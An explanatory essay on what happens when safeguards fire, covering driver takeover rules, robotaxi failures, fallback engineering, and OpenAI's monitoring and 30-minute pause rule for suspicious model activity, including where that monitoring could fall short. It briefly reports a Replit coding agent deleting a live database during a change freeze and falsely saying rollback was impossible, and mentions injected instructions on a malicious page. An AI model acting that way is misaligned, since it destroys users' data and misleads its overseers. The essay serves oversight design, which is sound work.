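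This check is meant to catch the driver who grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone, and one of the draft's criteria was where the user is looking. Weeks before the vote, the drafters were still arguing over whether the gaze had to be on "a" or "the" area relevant to driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, an April 2026 proposal used "the" and defined the area as a set of zones made up of the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Depending on the car and the situation, the user may need to have looked at only one zone or at several.

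Eye tracking can easily detect a glance at the windscreen, but it can't show whether the driver is thinking about something else. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) made this objection in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, which concerns separate UN rules for systems where the driver stays responsible throughout. The objection is weaker for a takeover, where the car needs to confirm readiness once rather than for hours. Even so, a driver who looks up from a film can pass a gaze test before working out why the car is handing over control. Requiring drivers to look at several zones would help, given how rarely the British participants checked their mirrors.

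The 2026 rules leave more of this to the manufacturer than Regulation 157 does. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring after sale, the manufacturer's safety management and a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. This lets a manufacturer allow 20 seconds where drivers need that long, but an inspector has to judge whether the evidence about drivers is sound. The draft guidance at least says that test participants should resemble the car's future users and should not all be engineers.

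### Thirty minutes to dismiss an alarm

OpenAI's procedure for suspicious AI activity also defaults to stopping if nobody responds, but it allows much more time. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can determine conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

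The burden of proof is on the people who want to continue, so both "we're still looking into it" and "it's probably nothing" lead to a pause. This may be sensible, given the break-even formula. If a needless pause costs $1 million and letting a real breach continue costs $50 million (both invented figures), pausing is better whenever the alarm has more than about a 2% chance of being real.

OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system picking up the activity, and the 30-minute wait comes on top of that, so an hour could pass between detection and pause. An agent that takes two actions a second could take 7,200 actions in that hour, and Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in less time. The rule might stop a long intrusion partway through, but it's far too slow to prevent a single destructive command. To prevent one, the operator needs the blocks on network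 access and code execution that OpenAI introduced alongside the rule.

It is also unclear what happens if nobody answers the page. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run stops if staff can't clear the alarm in time. But OpenAI itself says the teams are expected to pause it, which requires someone to be available. If no software enforces the deadline, the run will continue when nobody responds, even though the policy is to stop it. A timer that automatically paused the run after 30 minutes would enforce the policy.

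OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a more powerful model then in development, it extended the requirement to all other tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate how much computing the monitoring uses overall.

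A countdown starts only if the monitor detects something. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research at Anthropic and elsewhere that found a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told the magazine that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning. The detectors that read internal activity provide a second source of evidence, though they may also miss things.

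Sometimes an operator can avoid the countdown. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a monitor for long-running agents that pauses a suspicious session and then lets the user decide whether it should continue. Pausing first is better when it wastes few resources, because the agent can do nothing further while the user is away. Pausing a large training run leaves many expensive chips idle, which is probably why OpenAI gives its staff half an hour in that case.

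### Why people miss the moment

People are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by wartime radar operators who were missing submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer that moved one small step around a blank dial each second, and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. This decline is called the *vigilance decrement*.

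Even reviewers who aren't tired are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for particular objects in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Making a system more reliable therefore makes its remaining errors harder for a person to catch.

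*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) with students who watched gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, those students noticed it 59% of the time, while students with no aid noticed 97% of the same problems. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, about two thirds followed it.

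These were laboratory tasks, and trained professionals may do better, but the same weaknesses appear in real cars. Hua and colleagues cite studies in which users of self-driving features slept, left the driver's seat or drove while drunk. In the British simulator drives, the request came within four minutes, so the results are weak evidence about drivers who have had nothing to do for an hour. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't remove the bias.

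### Letting the default carry the safety case

One solution is to design the system as if nobody will ever answer. In the formula, that means checking whether the result is still acceptable when *r* is zero. If it is, an unresponsive overseer wastes time and money but doesn't make the system dangerous. Uber's car failed this test. A car under Regulation 157 is meant to pass it, since it stops by itself if the driver never responds.

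A car that stops in a live motorway lane when its countdown expires has followed its default but may still cause a crash. The safety case therefore has to cover what happens after the countdown as well as the countdown itself.

A safe default also gives no protection against a wrong answer. Suppose again that 1% of the shop's refunds are harmful and silence means "stop". A hurried reviewer who answers 90% of requests but approves half of the harmful ones lets through an average of $9 of harm per request. With the riskier default, a careful reviewer who answers only half the requests but never makes a mistake lets through $10. The hurried reviewer's mistakes cancel nearly all the benefit of the safer default. In a car, the equivalent is a driver who takes the wheel at once but goes on playing Tetris, cancelling a stop that might have been safer.

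Designers can measure how reliably a reviewer catches fraud. Some airport X-ray machines insert pictures of fake weapons into images of real luggage and record whether the screener spots them. The shop could similarly add a few made-up fraudulent requests to the queue each day. If a reviewer approves too many of them, the software can stop accepting that reviewer's approvals and treat the requests as unanswered.

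## What the system does after the safeguard fires

When a countdown runs out or a watchdog trips, the simplest fallback is to cut the power. This works for a lawn mower, but fail-operational systems have to keep some functions running after the main job has stopped, even if they are partly broken.

| System | Harm from simply switching off | What the fallback keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | Overheating and a burst tank | Cooling and stirring |
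| Drone | A fall onto whatever is below | Flight, until it can land |
| Spacecraft | Flat batteries and no contact with Earth | Power, warmth and a radio link |
| Insulin pump | Dangerously high blood sugar within hours | A cautious dose of insulin |
| Robotaxi | A crash or a blocked road | Steering and braking, until it is out of traffic |

### Shutting down in order

Suppose two chemicals flow into a tank and give off heat as they react, while a stirrer mixes them and cold water runs through a jacket around the tank. If a safeguard cuts all power, the chemicals stop flowing in, but the stirring and cooling stop too. The chemicals already in the tank keep reacting and heating up, which speeds up the reaction, and the pressure may burst the tank.

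A *sequenced shutdown* stops the supply first and keeps the stirrer and the cooling running until the reaction has died down. The cooling pump therefore needs backup power, and the controller must keep working until the sequence ends.

Pipelines have a similar problem. When a valve stops moving liquid suddenly, the pressure behind it jumps by

pressure rise = density × speed of the pressure wave × change in flow speed

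For oil with a density of 850 kg per cubic metre, a pressure-wave speed of 1,000 metres per second and a flow of 2 metres per second, suddenly stopping the flow raises the pressure by 1.7 million pascals, or about 17 times atmospheric pressure. The full rise occurs if the valve closes before the wave travels to the far end of the pipe and back, which takes 20 seconds in a 10 km pipe. A valve that closes quickly to contain a leak could therefore burst the pipe somewhere else. Closing it over a few minutes avoids most of the surge but lets more oil escape from the leak.

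A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but its fuel initially keeps producing heat at about 6 or 7% of full power. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is around 200 megawatts, and still perhaps 15 a day later. At Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake. The tsunami then cut power to their cooling systems, and all three cores melted.

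### A drone without a link

A drone that loses its radio link can hover, land or fly home. Hovering suits a brief loss of signal because the drone stays where the pilot last saw it, but hovering drains the battery. Landing at once uses the least power but may put the drone on a motorway or in a lake. Many drones hover for a few seconds, climb to a height the pilot has chosen, and fly back to the recorded take-off point.

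Flying home works only if the pilot's settings still fit the surroundings. A drone that climbs to 40 metres clears most houses but not a 60-metre crane. If the drone took off from a moving boat, the recorded takeoff point may now be open water.

Wind can also make the return much longer than the outward flight. Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second through the air, with a wind of 10 metres per second behind it. It covers 3 km in 2 minutes. On the way back it flies at only 5 metres per second over the ground, so the return takes 10 minutes. If the drone turns back when half its battery is left, it will run out of power before it gets home. A better rule is to continually estimate the power needed to return and use that to decide when to turn back.

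Before take-off, operators of larger drones plan a route for the drone to follow if it loses its control link, because pilots sharing the airspace need to know where an unresponsive drone is going. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, a small robotic helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault prevented it from returning to base as it should have, and it flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before the operators regained control. Lost-link routines need their own tests because operators rarely see them run.

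### Safe mode and Voyager 2

A spacecraft in *safe mode* stops its experiments, switches off nonessential equipment, points its solar panels at the Sun if it has any, and waits for instructions. This works well while the spacecraft is coasting through space, when a week's delay usually does little harm. But if it entered safe mode during the engine burn that puts it into orbit around a planet, it would fly past the planet while it waited.

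NASA's New Horizons entered safe mode ten days before its July 2015 flyby of Pluto, after its computer became overloaded. Engineers needed about three days to resume the observations. They had programmed the spacecraft to recover from a fault during the flyby itself and return to its observation plan without waiting for instructions from Earth.

If the fault is in the radio, however, the spacecraft cannot receive instructions, so it relies on a *command-loss timer*. Each valid command from Earth restarts the timer. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft tries a spare receiver or another antenna in case its own equipment is at fault.

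Such a timer has both disrupted and restored controllers' ability to command Voyager 2, which was launched in 1977. In April 1978, controllers were busy with a problem on Voyager 1 and forgot to send Voyager 2 a command for a week. The timer ran out, and the spacecraft switched to its spare receiver. This was a false trip, since the main receiver was working. The spare had a fault that stopped it from following small changes in radio frequency, so it could not pick up commands. Twelve hours later the spacecraft switched back to the main receiver, which worked for about half an hour and then failed permanently. The controllers had to wait another week for the timer to switch the spacecraft to the spare again. They then learned to adjust their transmissions to the spare's narrow range, and Voyager 2 has depended on it ever since.

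On 21 July 2023, controllers sent commands that mistakenly turned Voyager 2's antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. The spacecraft was 12.3 billion miles away, so the centre of its beam missed Earth by more than 400 million miles. Voyager 2 could neither receive commands nor send back data.

In this case the fallback was a scheduled reset. Voyager 2 automatically resets its orientation several times a year to keep its antenna pointed at Earth. The next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the mistake, and NASA expected it to restore contact. Controllers restored it sooner. After large antennas picked up a faint carrier signal, a station near Canberra sent a high-power command to turn the spacecraft back toward Earth. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the reply took another 18.5 hours. Data began to arrive on 4 August.

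A scheduled reset happens whether or not the spacecraft detects a fault, so it is a good backup for mistakes the designers did not foresee. The reset would not have helped if the faulty commands had also changed the schedule.

### A cautious dose for 90 minutes

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump adjusts its background dose every five minutes, using readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. If the readings stop, the pump can't calculate how much insulin the user needs. Stopping insulin could cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, within hours. Continuing a high dose could make the user lose consciousness even sooner.

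The pump switches to a fixed, deliberately low dose, which it calculates from the user's recent history. According to Medtronic's manual, this can last at most 90 minutes. The pump then returns to manual mode and delivers the background doses that the user and their doctor programmed earlier. It also switches to the low dose after four hours at its maximum automatic rate or two and a half hours at its minimum, because either may mean that the sensor is wrong.

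The time limit matters because a fixed dose doesn't adjust for meals or exercise, and a dose that is slightly too low does more harm the longer it lasts. Manual mode doesn't adjust for them either, but the user knows that the automatic system is off and can measure their own blood sugar. A user who sleeps through the alarm at least gets a dose that a doctor has considered.

### Where a car may stop

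A car has to reach its safe state, called the mitigated risk condition, among other traffic. One version of the UN forum's rules of 24 June 2026 is UN Regulation No. 185. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but under a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, the Regulation counts as adopted only if no more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months.

The earlier name, "minimal risk condition", suggested that the system would find the safest possible state. *Minimal risk condition* (2020) shows that BSI, the British standards body, weakened its definition. In January the definition required the likelihood of a collision to be "minimised", but by June it required the car to reach a stable, stopped condition that would "reduce" the risk. "Mitigated" fits the weaker definition better, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may be safer than one driving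 blind but still not be safe.

The rules specify when a car must try to reach this state, but not where it should stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises a proposed guide to the rules, the car should come to a full stop with its parking brake on. Possible stopping places range from its own lane to the hard shoulder or the nearest parking space. ISO (2024) similarly sorts the manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and on the shoulder.

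This flexibility makes sense, because a car with a broken axle can't reach a parking space. But it also makes it hard to count a poor stop as a failure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International pointed out in April 2026 that the UN text did not require manufacturers to report a car that reached the required condition in an unsafe place, or define "unsafe place". In September the UK still listed open questions about the definition and about what a car must do after it stops, also according to GlobalAutoRegs.

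### The case for a minimum standard

Bryant Walker Smith, an American law professor, has argued for years that the concept needs a minimum standard. In a 2022 article for Stanford CIS, Smith separates two conditions that the old term combines. The *attainable* condition is the best the automated system can achieve in its current state. The *expected* condition is what a working system should achieve, given the rest of the vehicle and the road. The expected condition should mean stopping outside active traffic lanes unless the vehicle or the road prevents this.

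Smith uses three cases to show the difference. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets both conditions. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may not be able to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best it can do, but Smith still counts this as a failure, though not necessarily one that deserves blame, because a working system would have reached the shoulder.

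A Level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Without a minimum standard for that condition, the definition is circular, because any state the car can reach would qualify. Even a Level 3 car that stops in its lane when the driver doesn't respond would then count as Level 4.

Smith admits that it is hard to say where the automated system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake motor, for example, could belong to either. But SAE International's existing definitions already depend on this distinction. Manufacturers also shouldn't get an easier standard by skimping on backup sensors, as they would if the standard depended on the system's own limits.

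China has gone some way towards setting a floor. Its mandatory standard, published in July 2026 and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires a Level 3 car to be able to change lanes and to aim for a roadside stop that doesn't obstruct traffic. The car may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. If "severe failure" includes the loss of the car's sensors, the car's response to the deer collision would be acceptable under the Chinese standard but not under Smith's. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

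### Cruise, October 2023

Pulling over can be the wrong fallback. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software had lost track of her and misclassified the collision as a side impact. The fallback for a side impact was to pull over, so the car started moving again with her underneath, reaching more than 7 mph and dragging her about 20 feet.

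The car would have done less harm if it had simply stayed where it was after the collision. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software so that they would stay put after more kinds of collision. The company estimated in its recall notice that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles.

The accident does not refute Smith's standard, which excuses a stop in the lane when the surroundings prevent anything better, as a person under the car plainly does. But the car can apply that exception only if it detects the person. After a collision, the sensors and software used to choose the fallback may themselves have just failed, so there is a good case for keeping the car still until someone has looked underneath.

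### Waymo, December 2025

Staying still can also do harm. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. The worker advises the car but does not steer it (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

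Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But their requests for confirmation came in a burst and created a backlog, so some cars waited at junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was new, and admits it needed to adapt them to its current scale.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in January that requests began to rise far above their usual number at about 5 p.m., five hours after the first signals failed, and that it suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted, under the regulator's definition, as needing outside help. The NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis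 therefore appears to count stops as cars. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), is less reassuring. It identifies 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold.

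The two accounts also conflict on timing. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours, but firefighters sent to the damaged substation at 2:18 p.m. had to move one of the cars out of the way. Most reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, which turns away new passengers but does not clear the cars already on the street. SFMTA acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

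Some experts told Axios they suspected a loss of mobile coverage, but Waymo blamed the volume of requests in its filing. Smith raises another possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*: a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so a worker might have had to free one car before a response to the next would help.

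### When requests outrun answers

A queue like this can form quickly, even in a service that normally has plenty of staff. Suppose a company has 800 cars and 20 remote workers, who each take half a minute to answer a request. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send 10 a minute, so the workers are busy only a quarter of the time.

During a power cut, each moving car sends a request every 16 minutes on average. With all 800 moving, that makes 50 requests a minute, 10 more than the workers can answer. The queue does not grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If *Q* cars have stopped to wait, the number changes each minute by

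(800 − *Q*) ÷ 16 − 40

This reaches zero when *Q* is 160. At that point, a fifth of the fleet is stopped at junctions, and each car waits 160 ÷ 40 = 4 minutes for an answer.

Now suppose the scenes are so confusing that each answer takes 45 seconds, 50% longer than before. The workers can handle only 26.7 requests a minute, so the number of stopped cars more than doubles. The queue settles at about 373 cars, each waiting 14 minutes.

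The company would need at least 38 workers to keep up at the slower pace. Alternatively, the original 20 could keep up if requests were halved to 25 a minute. Waymo has mostly chosen to reduce requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. An alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase.

A car also needs a rule for when no answer comes. Waymo's cars stop, but stopping at a junction isn't safe. After a minute without an answer, a car could instead look for a place to park. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK has suggested that the UN drafters consider new requirements for cars whose expected remote support does not arrive. Smith thinks a car arguably belongs in Level 3 if it pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help when a human driver wouldn't.

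### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 were affected. The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said they were still investigating the cause.

Some robotaxis stood in the middle lanes of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting them, though the police reported no injuries.

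One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stuck on an elevated road, and a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that nobody answered Lu's calls to customer service. After about half an hour, a recorded message blamed a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded.

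If Lu's account is right, the car could still drive to a safer place, and neither the vehicle nor the road had prevented it from doing so earlier. Its first stop would then fail Smith's test. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost communication with Baidu's servers than had their driving software fail, and that they should ideally have pulled over. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggest that the fault triggered a "safe stop" whose designers may not have considered how traffic would be affected if many cars used it at once. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

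A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles nationwide, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026).

### When a whole fleet falls back

A *correlated fallback* happens when many machines fall back at the same time for the same reason. Engineers who evaluate a safeguard one vehicle at a time can easily miss this danger.

In two hypothetical fleets of 1,000 robotaxis, each car stops in its lane for ten minutes once in every 1,000 hours of driving. In the first fleet, the stops are independent, so on average 0.17 cars are stopped at any moment, and five or more are stopped together only about a millionth of the time. In the second, a server fault causes every stop and halts all 1,000 cars at once. An inspector who looked only at one car's record could not tell the two fleets apart.

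A thousand driverless cars stopping at once do more harm than a thousand stopping at different times, even if the total time lost is the same. Traffic can get round one stopped car, and the company can send someone to move it, but a thousand cars stopped together can close the roads that the recovery crews need. A human driver who falls ill also blocks a lane, but drivers across a city don't all fall ill at the same time.

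One remedy is a fallback that each car can complete with its own equipment, so that a car that stops because it lost the server doesn't need the server to pull over. Even then, a thousand cars looking for somewhere to park can run out of space. Waymo dealt with this during the blackout by telling its cars to pull over and park, then bringing them back to its depots in waves. Cars could also avoid stopping beside one another, and a company can send new software to a few cars before the rest, so that a fault stops only those few.

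According to Consumer Reports (2026), the draft UN rules covered both reaching a minimal risk condition and avoiding unreasonable disruption to traffic. These aims can conflict, and testing one car on a track won't show how badly. SFMTA wants companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to rehearse them with public agencies. It also wants data on where cars stop and for how long, which Waymo treats as confidential. Without that data, a city can't check whether a plan for 800 cars would work for 5,000.

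### Stopping an AI agent halfway

When a safeguard stops an AI agent, the agent may leave its work half done. Suppose an agent is raising a shop's prices by 10%, and the safeguard stops it after it has changed 6,730 of 10,000 products. Customers now see a mixture of old and new prices. The operator can finish the price change, reverse it, or leave the mixture in place while someone investigates.

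To finish the job, the operator needs a *checkpoint*, a saved record of progress from which work can resume. If the agent saves one after every 500 products, the latest was at 6,500. An agent that resumes there will raise the prices of 230 products a second time, for a total increase of 21%. The instruction "set the price to $11" would avoid this because it is *idempotent*, meaning that repeating it changes nothing. Payment services achieve the same effect by attaching a unique key to each payment, so they can recognise a repeated request and charge the customer only once.

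Frequent checkpoints take time, while infrequent ones lose more work when something fails. A formula that John Young published in 1974 gives the best interval when failures are random:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving takes 10 seconds and the agent fails every 5 hours on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 10 × 18,000) = 600 seconds, or ten minutes. The agent then spends about 1.7% of its time saving and loses about the same share to repeated work. The formula assumes that all work is equally easy to repeat. An agent should also save just before any step it can't undo, even if it saved recently.

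### Undoing the work

A *rollback* returns a system to an earlier state. Rollbacks are routine within a single database, which treats a group of changes as one *transaction* and discards them all if the group doesn't finish. If the shop's agent had put all 10,000 price changes into one transaction, stopping the agent partway through would have left every old price in place.

Rollback is harder when the work involves several companies. An agent planning a trip might book a flight and a hotel, then stop before it books the train. No single database covers all three, so the agent has to cancel each completed booking separately. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this method in 1987 and called such a series of steps a *saga*. Cancelling the hotel might be free, while cancelling the flight might cost $80. The agent can't undo an e-mail it has sent, so it can only follow up with an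 apology.

The order of the steps therefore matters, as it does in a chemical plant. An agent that first checks the train, then reserves the hotel with free cancellation, and buys the non-refundable flight last can stop safely at almost any point. Recording how to undo each step before taking it also helps, since an agent that has just malfunctioned can't be relied on to work this out afterwards. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, but the customer tried one anyway and it worked.

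Restoring the agent and restoring the outside world are separate tasks. If the operator returns the agent to a checkpoint from before a payment but doesn't reverse the payment, the agent may pay again. If the operator reverses the payment but doesn't update the agent's memory, the agent will carry on as if it had paid. A checkpoint can also preserve the original problem. If the agent read false instructions on a malicious web page at step 40, restoring it to a checkpoint from step 50 restores those instructions too.

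### Handing over to a backup

Some services pass the work to a weaker model when the main one fails or behaves suspiciously. This works well for routine questions from customers, who may notice only that the answers have become less helpful. Switching is riskier halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system, because a weaker model may misunderstand the plan and do more damage than a pause would. A backup with narrower permissions is safer there. It could check which steps have taken effect, cancel reservations and tell a person what remains.

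The backup also needs a record of what has been done and what remains. The main model's notes may be wrong, or may contain the malicious instructions that caused the problem. Tool logs are better evidence of which payments and messages were actually sent. An engineered system might instead switch to a trusted controller that needs only current measurements, not a record of the previous controller's goals.

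Correlated fallback can also overload backups. If a large model provider fails, thousands of customers may switch to the same rival within seconds. A rival running at 60% of its capacity can't handle extra load equal to 80% of that capacity. Its responses slow down, the customers' software times out and retries, and the retries add to the load. Programs can reduce the surge by waiting a random time before each retry and by keeping non-urgent work paused.

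## Switching automatically to a simpler trusted controller

*Runtime assurance* starts a fallback when something is about to go wrong, unlike the fallbacks described so far, which start after a failure such as a lost signal or a crashed program. A capable main controller that nobody has fully verified runs the machine, while a monitor tracks how close the machine is to danger. The monitor hands control to a simpler *trusted controller* at the last moment when that controller could still keep the machine safe.

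The method suits controllers that work well but are too complicated to prove safe, such as neural networks. Commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" if its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). A test aircraft flying nonstop would need about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. With runtime assurance, engineers verify the trusted controller and the monitor rather than the main controller, so they don't have to start again each time they change it.

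### Sha's Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known design, the *Simplex architecture*, in a 2001 paper called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, presents it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts:

- The **main controller** performs well, but nobody has fully verified it.
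- The **trusted controller** is less capable but simple enough to verify.
- The **decision logic** chooses which controller's commands reach the machine.

Sha illustrated the idea with a program that sorts lists. The program has a fast method that may contain bugs and a slow one that is proved correct. It tries the fast method first and checks that the result contains the original items in the right order. If it doesn't, the program sorts the original list with the slow method, so the final list is always correct even if the fast method is faulty. The program also needs a time limit in case the fast method never finishes.

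A car's decision logic has to act before a mistake does damage, because the car can't undo a metre it has already driven. A program that sorts a list can check the result afterwards, since a wrong order does no harm until someone uses the list.

### The last moment to switch

The *recoverable set* contains every state from which the trusted controller can keep the machine safe from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 mph toward a wall two feet away. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside the recoverable set because no brakes could stop it in time.

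The decision logic checks the machine at regular intervals and can't intervene between checks. It therefore has to look one interval ahead:

*Hand over if some state that the machine could reach before the next check lies outside the recoverable set.*

Take a car approaching an obstacle at speed *v*, whose trusted controller simply brakes at a rate *b*. The time between checks is *T*, and in that time the main controller could accelerate at up to *a*. In the worst case, the car speeds up for the whole interval and only then starts to brake, so it must switch at a distance of

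*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² ÷ 2*b*

At 15 metres per second, with 6 m/s² of braking, 0.1 seconds between checks and up to 2 m/s² of acceleration, the car could cover 1.51 metres before the next check and reach 15.2 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes another 19.25 metres:

1.51 + 19.25 = 20.76 metres, or about 20.8

The trusted controller takes over at the first check inside that distance. If the car was in fact travelling at a steady 15 metres per second, it covers 1.5 metres between checks, so it starts braking between 19.3 and 20.8 metres from the obstacle. It stops between half a metre and two metres short.

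Slower checks or weaker brakes move the switching point further out:

| Time between checks | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 20.8 m | 40.0 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 29.1 m | 50.4 m |
| 1 second | 40.1 m | 64.2 m |

If the monitor can't detect whether the road is wet, it has to assume weaker braking, and on dry days it interrupts the main controller almost twice as far away as necessary. The formula also assumes that the brakes work instantly. A delay of 0.2 seconds would add about 3 metres, so the time budget should include it.

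The monitor can wait a little longer before switching if it tests the actual command that the main controller proposes, as the algorithm in Hobbs and colleagues does. If that command is to hold 15 metres per second, the switching point moves in to 20.25 metres. If the main controller is already braking fully, it can keep control until 18.75 metres, where the trusted controller would also brake fully. This works only if the main controller can't change its command before the next check.

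For more complicated machines, engineers often use a cruder margin, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). They shrink the recoverable set according to how fast the machine's state can change and how long each interval lasts. The system switches to the simpler controller as soon as the machine leaves the smaller set.

### The fighter that pulls itself up

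In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took over less than 3,000 feet above the ground, rolled the jet upright and made it climb.

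Here the main controller is the pilot. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) uses such a system as an example and classes the pilot as the "unassured function", because a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or faint. The F-16's trusted controller can perform only one manoeuvre: rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g. A single fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify, and pilots trust it partly because they are trained to do the same.

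The system repeatedly calculates the path the jet would follow if the recovery began now and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* describes the steps in an open-source version intended for other aircraft. The software predicts a series of points along the escape path, each surrounded by a circle of uncertainty, and looks up the highest ground inside each circle. It then adds a buffer of a couple of hundred feet to allow for errors in the aircraft's position, the prediction and the map, and for the height lost while the computer works. If the path dips below the height of the ground plus the buffer, that escape path will soon be unavailable.

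An F-16 can climb steeply, but slower aircraft often escape more easily by turning. The open-source version therefore predicts three escapes: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It waits until the last workable escape is about to become impossible, then flies it.

### Why it waits for the pilot

Pulling up early would make any single dive safer but would disrupt low-level flying, so the designers wanted the system to act only after an alert pilot would have pulled up. They measured the timing with a quantity called *time available*, which is zero when a recovery started at that moment would just scrape the ground.

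In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers used the results to set a nuisance threshold of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that available doesn't count as a nuisance, because a pilot who knew about the danger would have pulled up by then.

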